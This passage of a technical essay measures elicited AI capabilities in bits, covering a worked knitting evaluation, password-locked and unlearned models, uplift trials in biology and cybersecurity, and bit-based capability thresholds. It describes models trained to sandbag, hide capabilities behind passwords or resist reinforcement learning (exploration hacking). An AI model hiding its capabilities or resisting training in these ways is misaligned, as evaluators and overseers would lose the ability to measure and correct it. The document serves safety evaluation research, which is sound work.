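- **Computation.** The tokens used per question, and any cost function or percentile behind a figure such as Pass's prompt value.
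- **Elicitation effort.** The people, hours, prompts and training runs, including those that failed.
- **What came free.** The version of the weights, and any software, documents or tools that the count leaves out.

### A worked evaluation

Suppose a team wants to measure how well a model can turn plain knitting instructions into standard abbreviations. One input is "Twelve stitches: knit four, purl two, knit to the end", and the correct output is "k4, p2, k6". An answer scores 1 if it matches the correct output and 0 otherwise. The team draws 60 rows of knitting at random for training, 200 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test.

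The team tries 32 prompts on the tuning rows and keeps the best, which lists the abbreviations. That prompt has 80 tokens and takes 240 bits to encode with the model. The team doesn't add the 5 bits needed to choose one of 32 prompts, because the 240 bits already specify the whole prompt.

Next, the team fine-tunes the model on the 60 training examples, with the prompt in place. Encoded after the prompt, these examples take 4,800 bits, of which 4,500 are for the instructions and 300 for the answers. Without the prompt, the answers would take 480 bits, because the model would have to learn the abbreviations from them. Adding the lengths of the prompt and the examples when encoded separately would therefore count 180 bits twice, giving 5,220 bits instead of the correct total of 5,040.

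The 300 bits for the answers depend on the order of the examples, so the team keeps that order fixed across its training runs, as Donoway and colleagues advise for comparisons. The final model's test loss is 3 bits per row, so the excess description length is 300 − 60 × 3 = 120 bits. The team reports this figure as evidence of what the model learned but doesn't add it to the total, because the 300 bits already include it.

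The team also leaves out the 2-million-bit adapter file that training produces, since anyone with the examples can repeat the training. But the team trained with four random seeds and kept the run that scored best on the tuning rows. Identifying that seed takes 2 bits, which the team adds because the examples don't contain them.

Finally, the model writes eight answers for each row, and a checker keeps the first one whose stitches add up to the stated number, or the first answer if none does. The checker has to specify how many stitches each abbreviation uses, and takes 1,600 bits to encode after the prompt and examples.

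Choosing one of eight answers provides at most 3 bits per row, and Levin's measure also adds 3 bits for eight times the computation. The team adds neither amount. Nobody has to supply the 3 bits for the choice, because the checker chooses without seeing the reference answers, and the profile lists the computation in tokens. If a knitter who knew the answers had chosen instead, the team would have reported up to 3,000 more bits for the 1,000 test rows.

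The additions total 240 + 4,800 + 2 + 1,600 = 6,642 bits. The team also tests every combination of them and encodes each combination from scratch so that shared information counts only once.

| Additions | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 20% |
| Prompt | 240 bits | 58% |
| Examples | 4,982 bits | 62% |
| Checker | 1,700 bits | 26% |
| Prompt and examples | 5,042 bits | 70% |
| Prompt and checker | 1,840 bits | 76% |
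| Examples and checker | 6,622 bits | 78% |
| All three | 6,642 bits | 84% |

The prompt adds 38 points to the bare model, 50 if the checker is already there, and only 6 if the examples are there too. The prompt and the examples largely duplicate each other, since either can show the model which abbreviations to use. The checker depends on them, because the bare model mostly answers in ordinary words that the checker can't parse. Shapley values would divide the 64-point improvement into 24.3 points for the prompt, 27.3 for the examples and 12.3 for the checker, but these averages don't show the overlap or the dependence.

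The team publishes the table of combinations together with this profile.

| Part of the profile | Entry |
|---|---|
| Bits by source, in order | Prompt 240, examples 4,800, choice of seed 2, checker 1,600 |
| Excess description length | 120 bits, already included in the examples |
| Score | 84% on 1,000 unused rows, with a standard error of about 1 point |
| Computation | 800 tokens per row, compared with 100 for a single answer |
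| Elicitation effort | 32 prompts and 4 training runs, 720,000 tokens on tuning rows, 6 hours of a knitter's time and 10 of an engineer's |
| Free | Post-trained weights, chat template, Python libraries, and a 4,000-bit script that trains and runs the model |
| Best known program without the model | 30,000 bits, scoring 71% |

The profile gives no number of bits for the model. The 30,000-bit program is an upper bound on the task's complexity at a target of 71%, and nobody has a program that reaches 84% without the model, so the team has no useful estimate of the total from which to calculate a share.

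According to the table of combinations, if the team publishes only its prompt, other people with the same model can expect to get about 58% of rows right. If it also publishes the checker, they can expect about 76% without training anything, though they will have to pay for eight answers per row.

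## Testing the method on models with known capabilities

The knitting team could count what it had supplied, but it had no independent record of what its model knew beforehand. A small count might come from a latent capability or from a flaw in the test, and a large one might mean that the team searched badly. To find out how often such counts are misleading, researchers need models whose capabilities they have set themselves. Shuffled labels, skills taught just before the measurement and random weights are partial checks. Researchers can get closer to an evaluator's real situation with models that show a capability only when given a password, models that never saw the relevant text, and models that developers have tried to make forget it.

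### Capabilities behind a password

A password-locked model does a task well when a password appears in the prompt, and otherwise answers like a much weaker model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models for five tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in code, answering multiple-choice questions, and applying simple functions in sequence. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

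Password-locked models suit this test because the password sets an upper bound on the task's conditional complexity. A password of six random tokens takes about 100 bits to write down, so the bound is about 100 bits plus the length of a fixed script. An elicitor who doesn't know the password will usually find a longer prompt or procedure, and the experiment measures the difference in length.

On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. The difference is much smaller when the demonstrations are measured in bits. A worked solution of 200 tokens takes 300 bits, assuming 1.5 bits per token. The answer to a four-way question takes 2 bits if the model is guessing, so 300 answers take 600 bits. Both figures leave out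 the questions, as prequential coding does.

The demonstrations can't have supplied all the capability that training on them restored. Training on one group of subjects usually restored performance on the others too, even when each group had its own password, though results varied among the multiple-choice subjects. On two of four tasks, training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the score.

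Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the performance on code and on explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. One of the methods used 32,000 marked attempts. At one bit per mark, that is about a hundred times as many bits as a single demonstration, although the model already had the capability in both cases.

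Most of these models got their lock in a late round of fine-tuning, which might make the lock unusually easy to undo. In small models that had the lock from the start of training, elicitation took two to four times as much data, but the total was still small.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on circuit-broken models, a tougher variety whose lock also disrupts their internal activity. The tasks were multiple-choice questions and code. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the results as showing that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden capabilities but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked for code. An evaluator who relied on steering would have concluded that the capabilities were absent.

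Le and colleagues then made steering work by setting the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly, rather than pushing it in a chosen direction as earlier attempts had. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores in eleven password-locked models, matching fine-tuning. On three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap. The method failed on circuit-broken models.

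In one model examined closely, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the setting crossed a threshold, then rose sharply. This is a problem for tracing a length–performance curve, because a search that improves an addition little by little shows no progress before the threshold and can miss a short solution.

The number of bits this method adds depends on how one describes the method. If it changes five layers, each with 4,096 numbers in its internal state, storing the five directions at 16 bits per number takes about 330,000 bits. A program can instead calculate the directions from two to five pairs of examples, but in the password-locked experiments, half of each pair came from the model running with the password, so the password's bits belong in the count. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that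 an evaluator who knows the password does not need elicitation. The paper instead produces that half of each pair by giving the locked model the opening of an answer, which recovers part of the capability.

### Models that never learned and models made to forget

Developers can filter documents about a subject out of the training data or try to remove the knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model that scored 70% on multiple-choice questions in sensitive areas of biology. Its score fell to between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

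Further training on at most 128 examples raised the score by more than 30 percentage points for every unlearning method that had left the model generally usable. After one method, no attack raised the score above 36%, but that method had cut the model's result on a conversation test from 78% of the maximum to 12%. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested unlearning methods on knowledge from pre-training and reports recovering at least 88% of the original accuracy for each method that had preserved the model's other abilities.

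Filtering the training data had a more lasting effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out similar biology text before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The effect withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method, quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. Text about other subjects contains almost no information about the missing one, so any knowledge the circuit-broken models regained must already have been in their weights. This is stronger evidence than a low bit count because the elicitor supplied almost nothing relevant.

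### From tokens to bits

Comparing present and absent capabilities in bits is easier with models that differ only in their training history. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology in different ways. They measured how much biology text each model needed to predict such text as well as a model trained on everything.

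The unlearned model needed 13 million tokens. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well needed 92 million. The unfiltered data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The filtered models needed roughly two-thirds of that amount, and the unlearned model needed less than a tenth.

Suppose that a model of this size needs 4 bits to encode each token of biology and that no text repeats. The additions then come to about 52 million bits for the unlearned model and 340 million and 370 million for the two filtered models. The training also mixed in an equal amount of other text, and counting it would roughly double all three figures.

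The filtered models needed about seven times as many bits as the unlearned model, a clear separation. But the unlearned model still needed 52 million bits, which is very large for a capability it is supposed to have. Vergara-Browne and colleagues brought out grade-school mathematics with a program of 4,358 bits. Unlearning may have destroyed part of the knowledge. The target was also more demanding, since matching another model's predictions across a whole subject takes more than passing a short test, and ordinary articles are an inefficient way to specify what is missing.

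Other experiments give less separation. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data for models with up to 1.8 billion weights, by dropping whole documents or masking individual tokens. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the same subject and similar tests in *DETER*. The table shows how much further training each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

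| Experiment | Unlearned model | Lighter filtering | Stricter filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | 13 million tokens | 85 million | 92 million |
| Rathi and Radford, medicine | taken as 1 | 1.5 times as much | 13 times as much |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | no comparable model | 0.10 million | 0.23 million |

In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the unlearned model and the one trained on filtered documents perform so similarly that a different test or training method might reverse their order. This is probably because document filters let short medical passages through. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. The absence of a capability is therefore a matter of degree, even when the experimenter controls the training data.

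The two groups overlap completely across experiments, so no fixed number of bits could sort the models correctly. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed 130 times less text than Shilov and colleagues' unlearned one, probably because the medical text used for training and testing came from the same collection of research papers, while pre-training had used educational web pages. A model can improve its predictions a good deal just by adapting to the style of such papers.

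The excess description length that Donoway and colleagues define could also make the groups harder to tell apart. It sums the amount by which the loss during training exceeds the final loss, and Rathi and Radford found that their unlearned model started with a much higher loss than the filtered ones but recovered quickly. Suppose the excess averages 1 bit per token over 13 million tokens for an unlearned model, and 0.15 bits per token over 85 million for a filtered one. Both then have an excess description length of about 13 million bits, although the filtered model needed more than six times as much text. Part of the unlearned model's total comes from repairing damage caused by the unlearning.

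An evaluator would do best to compare a model with two reference models of the same design, one trained with the material and one without it, using the same test and training procedure. This is affordable for a model with 254 million weights, but training a second copy of a leading commercial model on filtered data would cost about as much as training the first.

### False readings

A count can be low because the test questions and their answers were in the training data. One way to rule this out is to test a model trained only on text from before the subject existed. *Introducing talkie* describes models trained on text from before 1931, which should contain no Python, and tests them on Python problems. Each model gets some Python functions as examples and 100 attempts per problem. In one success, the model's function for decoding a shifted alphabet is almost the same as the encoding function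 in the prompt, with a plus sign changed to a minus. Memory of the test can't explain this, but the prompt supplied most of the answer, and choosing the successful attempt from 100 could add up to 6.6 bits.

A model can also score well on a test without having the capability being tested. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer scored 46% on their multiple-choice biology test. An instruction to do this takes perhaps 30 bits and requires no knowledge of biology, so a model that learned the habit in fine-tuning would seem to have latent knowledge of the subject. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a format in which the model never saw the options side by side.

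High counts often result from poor training. Any model will seem to lack a capability if the learning rate is too low, so Rathi and Radford chose, for each model, the rate that reached the target in the fewest steps. Poor examples have a similar effect. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a locked model to explain mistakes in code using reference explanations, and it never reached its unlocked performance, however many examples they used. Training it on explanations from the strong model it had originally learned to imitate brought it very close.

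Fine-tuning may be the wrong method. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. At 300 tokens per abstract and 2.5 bits per token, the abstracts take about 750,000 bits in total. At the same rate, the fine-tuning text takes about 380 million bits, counted once even though the models were trained on it twice. The abstracts help only with the questions they answer, but for those questions they add far fewer bits than fine-tuning does.

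Some models learn a subject slowly because earlier training has made them resistant to learning it. In addition to filtering, Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training. At about one billion weights, the resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens to match the unfiltered one, 20 times as many as a model that had only been filtered. Another filtered model, which went through unlearning after pre-training, did even worse on medical questions at first but needed only 0.15 million tokens, so a worse starting point doesn't explain the difference. Most of the 2.09 million tokens therefore seem to have been needed to overcome resistance to learning medicine rather than to supply missing medical knowledge.

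The resistance can also come from the model's behaviour during training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) created models that resisted reinforcement learning on selected tasks while keeping their performance on related ones. Training on supervised examples is a useful second check because it doesn't depend on the model producing good attempts of its own.

Putting the answer in the prompt can help show whether a model fails because its answers are suppressed or because it lacks the knowledge. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, models that had only been trained without the material could use an abstract in the prompt, while models with circuit breaking often failed even then. An evaluator who sees this failure should check that the model can read similar passages on other subjects. If it can, something is suppressing its answers on this subject.

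The hardest case to classify is one where the model has the parts of a capability but can't combine them. Suppose a model can apply any of 32 functions to a row of four digits, but fails when it has to apply two in succession and give only the final row. There are 1,024 ordered pairs of functions, and training on final answers might have to cover most of them. One answer for each pair would total about 13,600 bits. An instruction to write down the intermediate row might take 40 bits and work for every pair.

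The large figure is reasonable if the model must answer at once, and the small one if it may write out its steps. An evaluator can find out whether the functions or their combination caused the failure by testing each function alone, then testing pairs with the intermediate row supplied. A model that passes both tests but still fails to give the final row unaided can apply each function but can't chain them without writing out its steps.

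## Comparing the figures with trials of people using models

A count of bits describes an addition that somebody has already found, but doesn't show how many other people could find it or what they could do with the model's answers. Randomised trials measure this more directly by comparing the results of people assigned to attempt a task with or without a model. A trial fixes the help and time available and measures the score people reach, whereas description length measures the help needed to reach a given score.

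Researchers call the difference between the groups uplift, and some developers' safety policies use the same idea. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, notes that uplift studies can be harder tests than benchmarks and closer to the real risk. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the label doesn't specify the design, the quantity being estimated, or the direction of the effect, which can be negative if a model gives bad advice.

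The comparison group usually has internet access, so uplift measures what the model adds beyond what a search engine provides. For example, a model that can name every bird on a checklist adds little for people who can look the names up.

### Skill and access

Comparing people who have access to the model with people who don't gives an average effect. To find out whether the model helps beginners more than specialists, researchers recruit both and randomise access within each group. They can also run the model on its own. Suppose such a trial gives these success rates.

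| | Without the model | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Experts | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Model alone | | 45% | |

Access to the model raises novices' scores by 30 points and experts' by 10, so the main effect of access is the average, 20 points. Experts lead novices by 40 points without the model and by 20 with it, so the main effect of skill is 30 points. The interaction is the experts' gain minus the novices', 10 − 30 = −20 points, which means the model helps experts less. Novices with the model do slightly worse than the model alone, while experts with it do 15 points better than the model alone, so only the experts add something on balance.

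The sign of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure success. If novices go from 1% to 5% and experts from 50% to 70%, experts gain more in percentage points (20 against 4), but the novices' odds of success rise about fivefold and the experts' only 2.3-fold. A trial should therefore report all the success rates.

Interactions are also hard to measure. With four groups of equal size and similar variation, the standard error of the difference between the gains is twice that of the average gain. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times as many people. And because researchers can't assign expertise at random, the interaction may reflect other differences between novices and experts, such as motivation.

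The model-only arm also has an elicitor, the person who writes the prompt and sets up the tools. Readers who don't know how long that prompt is can't tell how much of the model-only score to credit to the model.

### Four trials

Four of the most informative recent trials cover biology and cybersecurity. In biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical laboratory work, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested work done on a computer. In cybersecurity, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) compared people at different skill levels in a trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and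 colleagues, 2026) studied penetration testing, in which people look for weaknesses in a system with its owner's permission.

| Trial | Participants and time | Without the model | With the model | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, 8 weeks | 6.6% completed the core tasks | 5.2% | Ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | about 5% accuracy | about 17% | Odds ratio 4.16, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87 |
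| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people in several skill tiers, up to 8 hours | baseline for the gains | on the easiest challenge, novices gained 18 points and technical users 5 | Generally not statistically significant |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 people in 20 matched pairs, 8 hours | mean score 26.75 | 65.95 | Higher score with the model in 18 of 20 pairs, p < 0.001 |

The laboratory trial found no uplift on its main measure. Four of 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 who had only the internet. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that people with a model are 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a modest loss to a large gain.

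METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says the result mattered because nobody knew before the trial whether a novice could turn a model's knowledge into laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

On the computer-based tasks, by contrast, uplift was large. The odds ratio of 4.16 means that accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. Part of the study wasn't randomised, because ten participants alternated between having and not having models in a fixed order. On one of the eight benchmarks, people with models did no better. Both groups received the main scientific paper behind that task, so the control group already had much of the information that a model might have supplied. This resembles the earlier case in which the prompt and the weights contain the same answer.

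Zhang and colleagues also had results from experts and from models working alone. Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. But models alone often beat novices using them. On one benchmark, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. Picking the best of eight models after seeing the results would add 3 bits of selection, but that is little help compared with the size of the gap.

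The RAND trial comes closest to the full design of skill and access. On the easiest challenge, novices gained 13 points more than technical users, which would fit the idea that models reduce differences in skill. But if the 157 people were split evenly among four groups, the standard error of that difference would be about 16 points with success rates near 50%, and about 13 with rates near 20%. The result is therefore also consistent with equal gains, or with larger gains for the technical users. Almost nobody completed the harder challenges with or without a model, so those results provide hardly any information about uplift.

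In the penetration-testing trial, the model clearly helped, but the best score, 158, came from someone working without it. The researchers also ran the same model as an autonomous agent. It scored 76, more than the average person using the model, but did not get into the internal part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 people with the model got in, compared with three of the 20 without it. The person and the model together seem to achieve something that neither usually achieves alone. But the researchers ran the agent only once, and an agent that gets in half the time could still have failed on that run.

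### From an answer to a finished task

A low bit count means a short addition is enough for somebody who knows what to add. A novice has to find that addition, recognise whether the answer is right, and then carry out the work. A novice who fails at any of these stages loses the benefit.

Transcripts from the laboratory trial make it possible to separate the stages for one task. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials for it. The original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the correct materials, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate in the practical stage was therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

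The correction changes the explanation for the low success rate. The original figures suggested that most people failed because they lacked practical skill, which no prompt could easily supply. In the corrected figures, about half of the people who requested materials failed earlier, at a step that required only information. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice there. If all 60 people had got that step right and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the step right may also have been better in the laboratory.

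People also struggled to judge the answers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 83% of people with models tried to check the models' answers. But when they reported being completely certain, people with models were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. A bit count misses this problem because its scoring function already identifies the correct answer.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study at Amazon, likewise found a gap between good answers and uplift. Non-experts wrote plans in four areas of weapons risk, and experts graded them without knowing who had used a model. Plans made with a model sometimes got expert-level ratings for instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift in only one area, which wasn't biology.

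Its design distinguishes help with starting a plan from help with improving one. One group worked with the model from the outset, another worked without it, and a third made a plan without the model, then used the model to revise it the next day. The group without the model didn't return for a second day, so the before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's help from the benefit of extra time. Adding a group that revised its plans using only the internet would solve this.

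Trials also record the help people give a model after the opening prompt. In the penetration-testing trial, the 20 people using the model intervened 1,131 times, or about 57 times each, and in nearly half of those interventions they told the model what to do next. If the average message had 30 tokens at three bits per token, each person supplied about 5,000 bits after the opening prompt. Some interventions may have mattered far more than others. Fifteen of the 20 participants using the model also went outside the authorised scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. A profile that gave only the score and the number of bits would omit this difference in behaviour.

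Some of the uplift may come from motivation rather than information. Aguirre and colleagues found the largest gains for novices on the first questions of each challenge, and suggest that the model gave them a mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Refusals worked against these gains. Half of the people with access had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

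### Small samples and replaced models

The laboratory trial is large for its kind, but too few participants succeeded to give a precise estimate. Its main result is compatible with models reducing the completion rate by three-quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. A trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6% to 12%.

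*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should concentrate on how uplift happens and how different people use AI, since no objective rule determines how large a study should be. It recommends observing participants directly and recording their individual characteristics. These methods can show where people get stuck, as the transcripts of the laboratory trial did, but not how common each problem is. The paper also acknowledges that larger studies are more likely to capture important interactions, and that a truly representative group is probably impossible to recruit.

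Models also change faster than researchers can publish. RAND's trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and was published in May. By June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) had reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could solve each of the trial's challenges in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. These included the ones that almost nobody in the trial had completed in eight hours.

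If a trial's participants represent the people of concern, their poor elicitation belongs in the estimate. But it is also a reason to distrust a low result, because a few hours of training, a published prompt or a better interface can make the estimate obsolete without any change to the model's weights. The laboratory participants had four hours of training in using models, and differences in their prior experience with models or biology didn't measurably affect how much the models helped. That check covered only one task, and most participants were near the bottom of the biology scale, so it is weak evidence about experts.

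### Do fewer bits mean more uplift?

If description length predicts how much a model helps people, novices should show more uplift on tasks that need fewer added bits. A novice can supply a short request, but not 1,000 bits of specialist method. Experts can write some of that method themselves, so their uplift should fall more slowly as the number of bits grows.

A test could use one model and 30 harmless tasks, such as repairing spreadsheets or converting knitting patterns. Researchers would first search for the shortest addition that brings the model to a set score on each task, using the same search budget for each. They would then have 200 novices attempt six tasks each, three with the model and three without, assigned at random. That gives 20 attempts per task under each condition, so the standard error of each task's uplift would be at most 16 points.

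Such noisy estimates could still reveal a pattern across tasks. If true uplift had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks and a correlation of −0.6 with the number of bits, the observed correlation would be about −0.47. Thirty tasks would usually be enough to distinguish that from zero.

The tasks would have to be about equally hard for people without the model. Naming the weekday for a date may take almost no added bits, but it will show almost no uplift because the control group can use an online calendar. Short additions that are hard to find would also break the pattern. A password-locked model needs only about 100 bits, but no novice will guess the password, so researchers should also record how much searching it took to find the addition.

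A correlation could also arise because some tasks are easier for everyone with a model. A stronger test would give the shortest known prompt to a random half of the novices who have the model. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model, 25% with it, and 60% with both the model and a 300-bit prompt. Suppose also that the model alone succeeds 65% of the time with the same prompt. Novices would then lose 35 percentage points by lacking the prompt and only about 5 in using the answers. If the prompt hardly helped, the obstacle would be judging the answers or doing the work, and the bit count would be a poor guide to uplift.

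None of the trials described above was designed to run this test, and it is unclear whether anyone else has run it. Existing results are mixed. Models given little more than the questions often outperform the novices using them, so people may not get a model's full benefit even when it needs little added to the questions. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 handle poor prompts much better than those in the laboratory trial did, and they expect more uplift in future trials.

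RAND's rerun of its challenges comes closest to a direct comparison. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and people did little beyond dealing with stalled processes, so the elicitor's contribution was probably small. But the researchers ran the agents themselves instead of giving them to novices. In one case, an agent also used progress that a different model had left on the target system, so some of its information came from neither the prompt nor the weights. The trial's participants had used older models as chatbots, so the rerun changed both the model and the scaffold. Giving novices the newer model both as a chatbot and as an agent would show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

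## Using description length in capability thresholds

A developer choosing safeguards for a new model can't wait months for the results of a trial like RAND's. Several companies have instead published policies with capability thresholds, and their evaluators judge before release whether a model has crossed one. Their judgment depends partly on how much information they add when eliciting a capability, so a threshold could limit that information to a set number of bits.

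### What current thresholds specify

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and that version was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework, but it later applied the existing thresholds to its Astra model. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has a chapter on safety and security, appeared in July 2025.

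| Policy | Example of a threshold | Whom the model helps | Elicitation expected of evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help in making or obtaining, and using, known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | No fixed amount, but "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Enough to detect the threshold level |
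| Google DeepMind | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale in chosen scenarios | Actors with low to medium resources | Scaffolding and other additions that later systems are likely to have |
| EU code | Each developer defines its own measurable tiers | The actors in the developer's risk scenarios | At least what those actors could manage |

Under the EU code, developers write the thresholds themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control.

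Higher thresholds assume more capable people. Anthropic's next one concerns a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. A model crosses it if the team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. One of OpenAI's "Critical" thresholds concerns experts who develop new threats.

These definitions describe the person and the result, but most don't specify how much the person may contribute. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is an exception. A model can cross it by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal", which informally limits the length of the prompt. A goal stated in 20 tokens takes about 60 bits, whereas each participant in the penetration-testing trial may have supplied about 5,000 bits of messages.

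OpenAI's lower threshold for cybersecurity, "High", requires the model to automate attacks or the discovery of weaknesses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a model might make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything. A threshold that allowed a few thousand bits of human direction would cover such models too.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, tried to set a fixed amount of elicitation and gave the example of using 1% of computing power for it. In October 2024 the company replaced that rule with a requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries, because specific methods could become outdated. It also acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will settle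 whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The rewrite also changed what happens at a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Under the current version, developers should give a strong argument that the risk is under control, and Anthropic presents its own analysis in periodic Risk Reports. A figure in bits would therefore be evidence in that argument rather than an automatic trigger for a pause.

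*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average codelength per token in bits, so a model that needs 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8. Evaluators can calculate it without eliciting anything, which removes one source of disagreement. But it is based on an average over a large body of text, so a model could gain a specialised ability with almost no change in perplexity.

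### A draft threshold in bits

To write a threshold in bits, a developer would first fix five things:

- the task T and the target score δ
- the longest addition allowed, b bits
- the reference machine, with a dated list of everything that comes free
- the computation allowed for each answer
- the search effort E, in hours of work at a stated level of skill and in tokens

A model with weights θ crosses the threshold if, within effort E, evaluators find a program P with

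len(P) ≤ b and score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ.

Without the search effort, this is the property that Vergara-Browne and colleagues call (b, δ)-adaptability. Whether a model has that property doesn't depend on whether anyone can find out. The draft threshold depends on what a particular search found, so evaluators can always decide whether a model has crossed it. They can also prove that a model has crossed it, because another team can run the same program on fresh questions.

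The limit on computation has a precedent in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for models to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive costs, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Without a limit on computation, evaluators could reach the draft threshold's target by paying for millions of attempts that the person of concern couldn't afford.

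The threshold also needs a rule for sampling error. If the target is 80% and a model gets 78% of 1,000 fresh items right, its true score could plausibly be between about 75.4% and 80.6%. A cautious developer would treat the threshold as crossed whenever that range reaches the target.

Fixing b leaves evaluators free to choose their method, so it avoids part of the problem that led Anthropic to drop its 1% rule. If someone invents a better way to elicit capabilities, evaluators can use it under the same limit. The search effort would still need revision, since an hour of work achieves more with better tools.

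### Setting b from what a person has

A developer could start with what the person of concern can write, buy or look up. Somebody who can describe a task in 150 tokens supplies about 450 bits. Pointing the model to a public document takes another 30 bits. Hiring a programmer for a day might add 2,000 bits of code, and a collection of worked examples might add thousands more.

This gives b a rough scale but ignores what the person knows. A beginner and a specialist can both type 450 bits, but perhaps only the specialist knows which 450 bits work.

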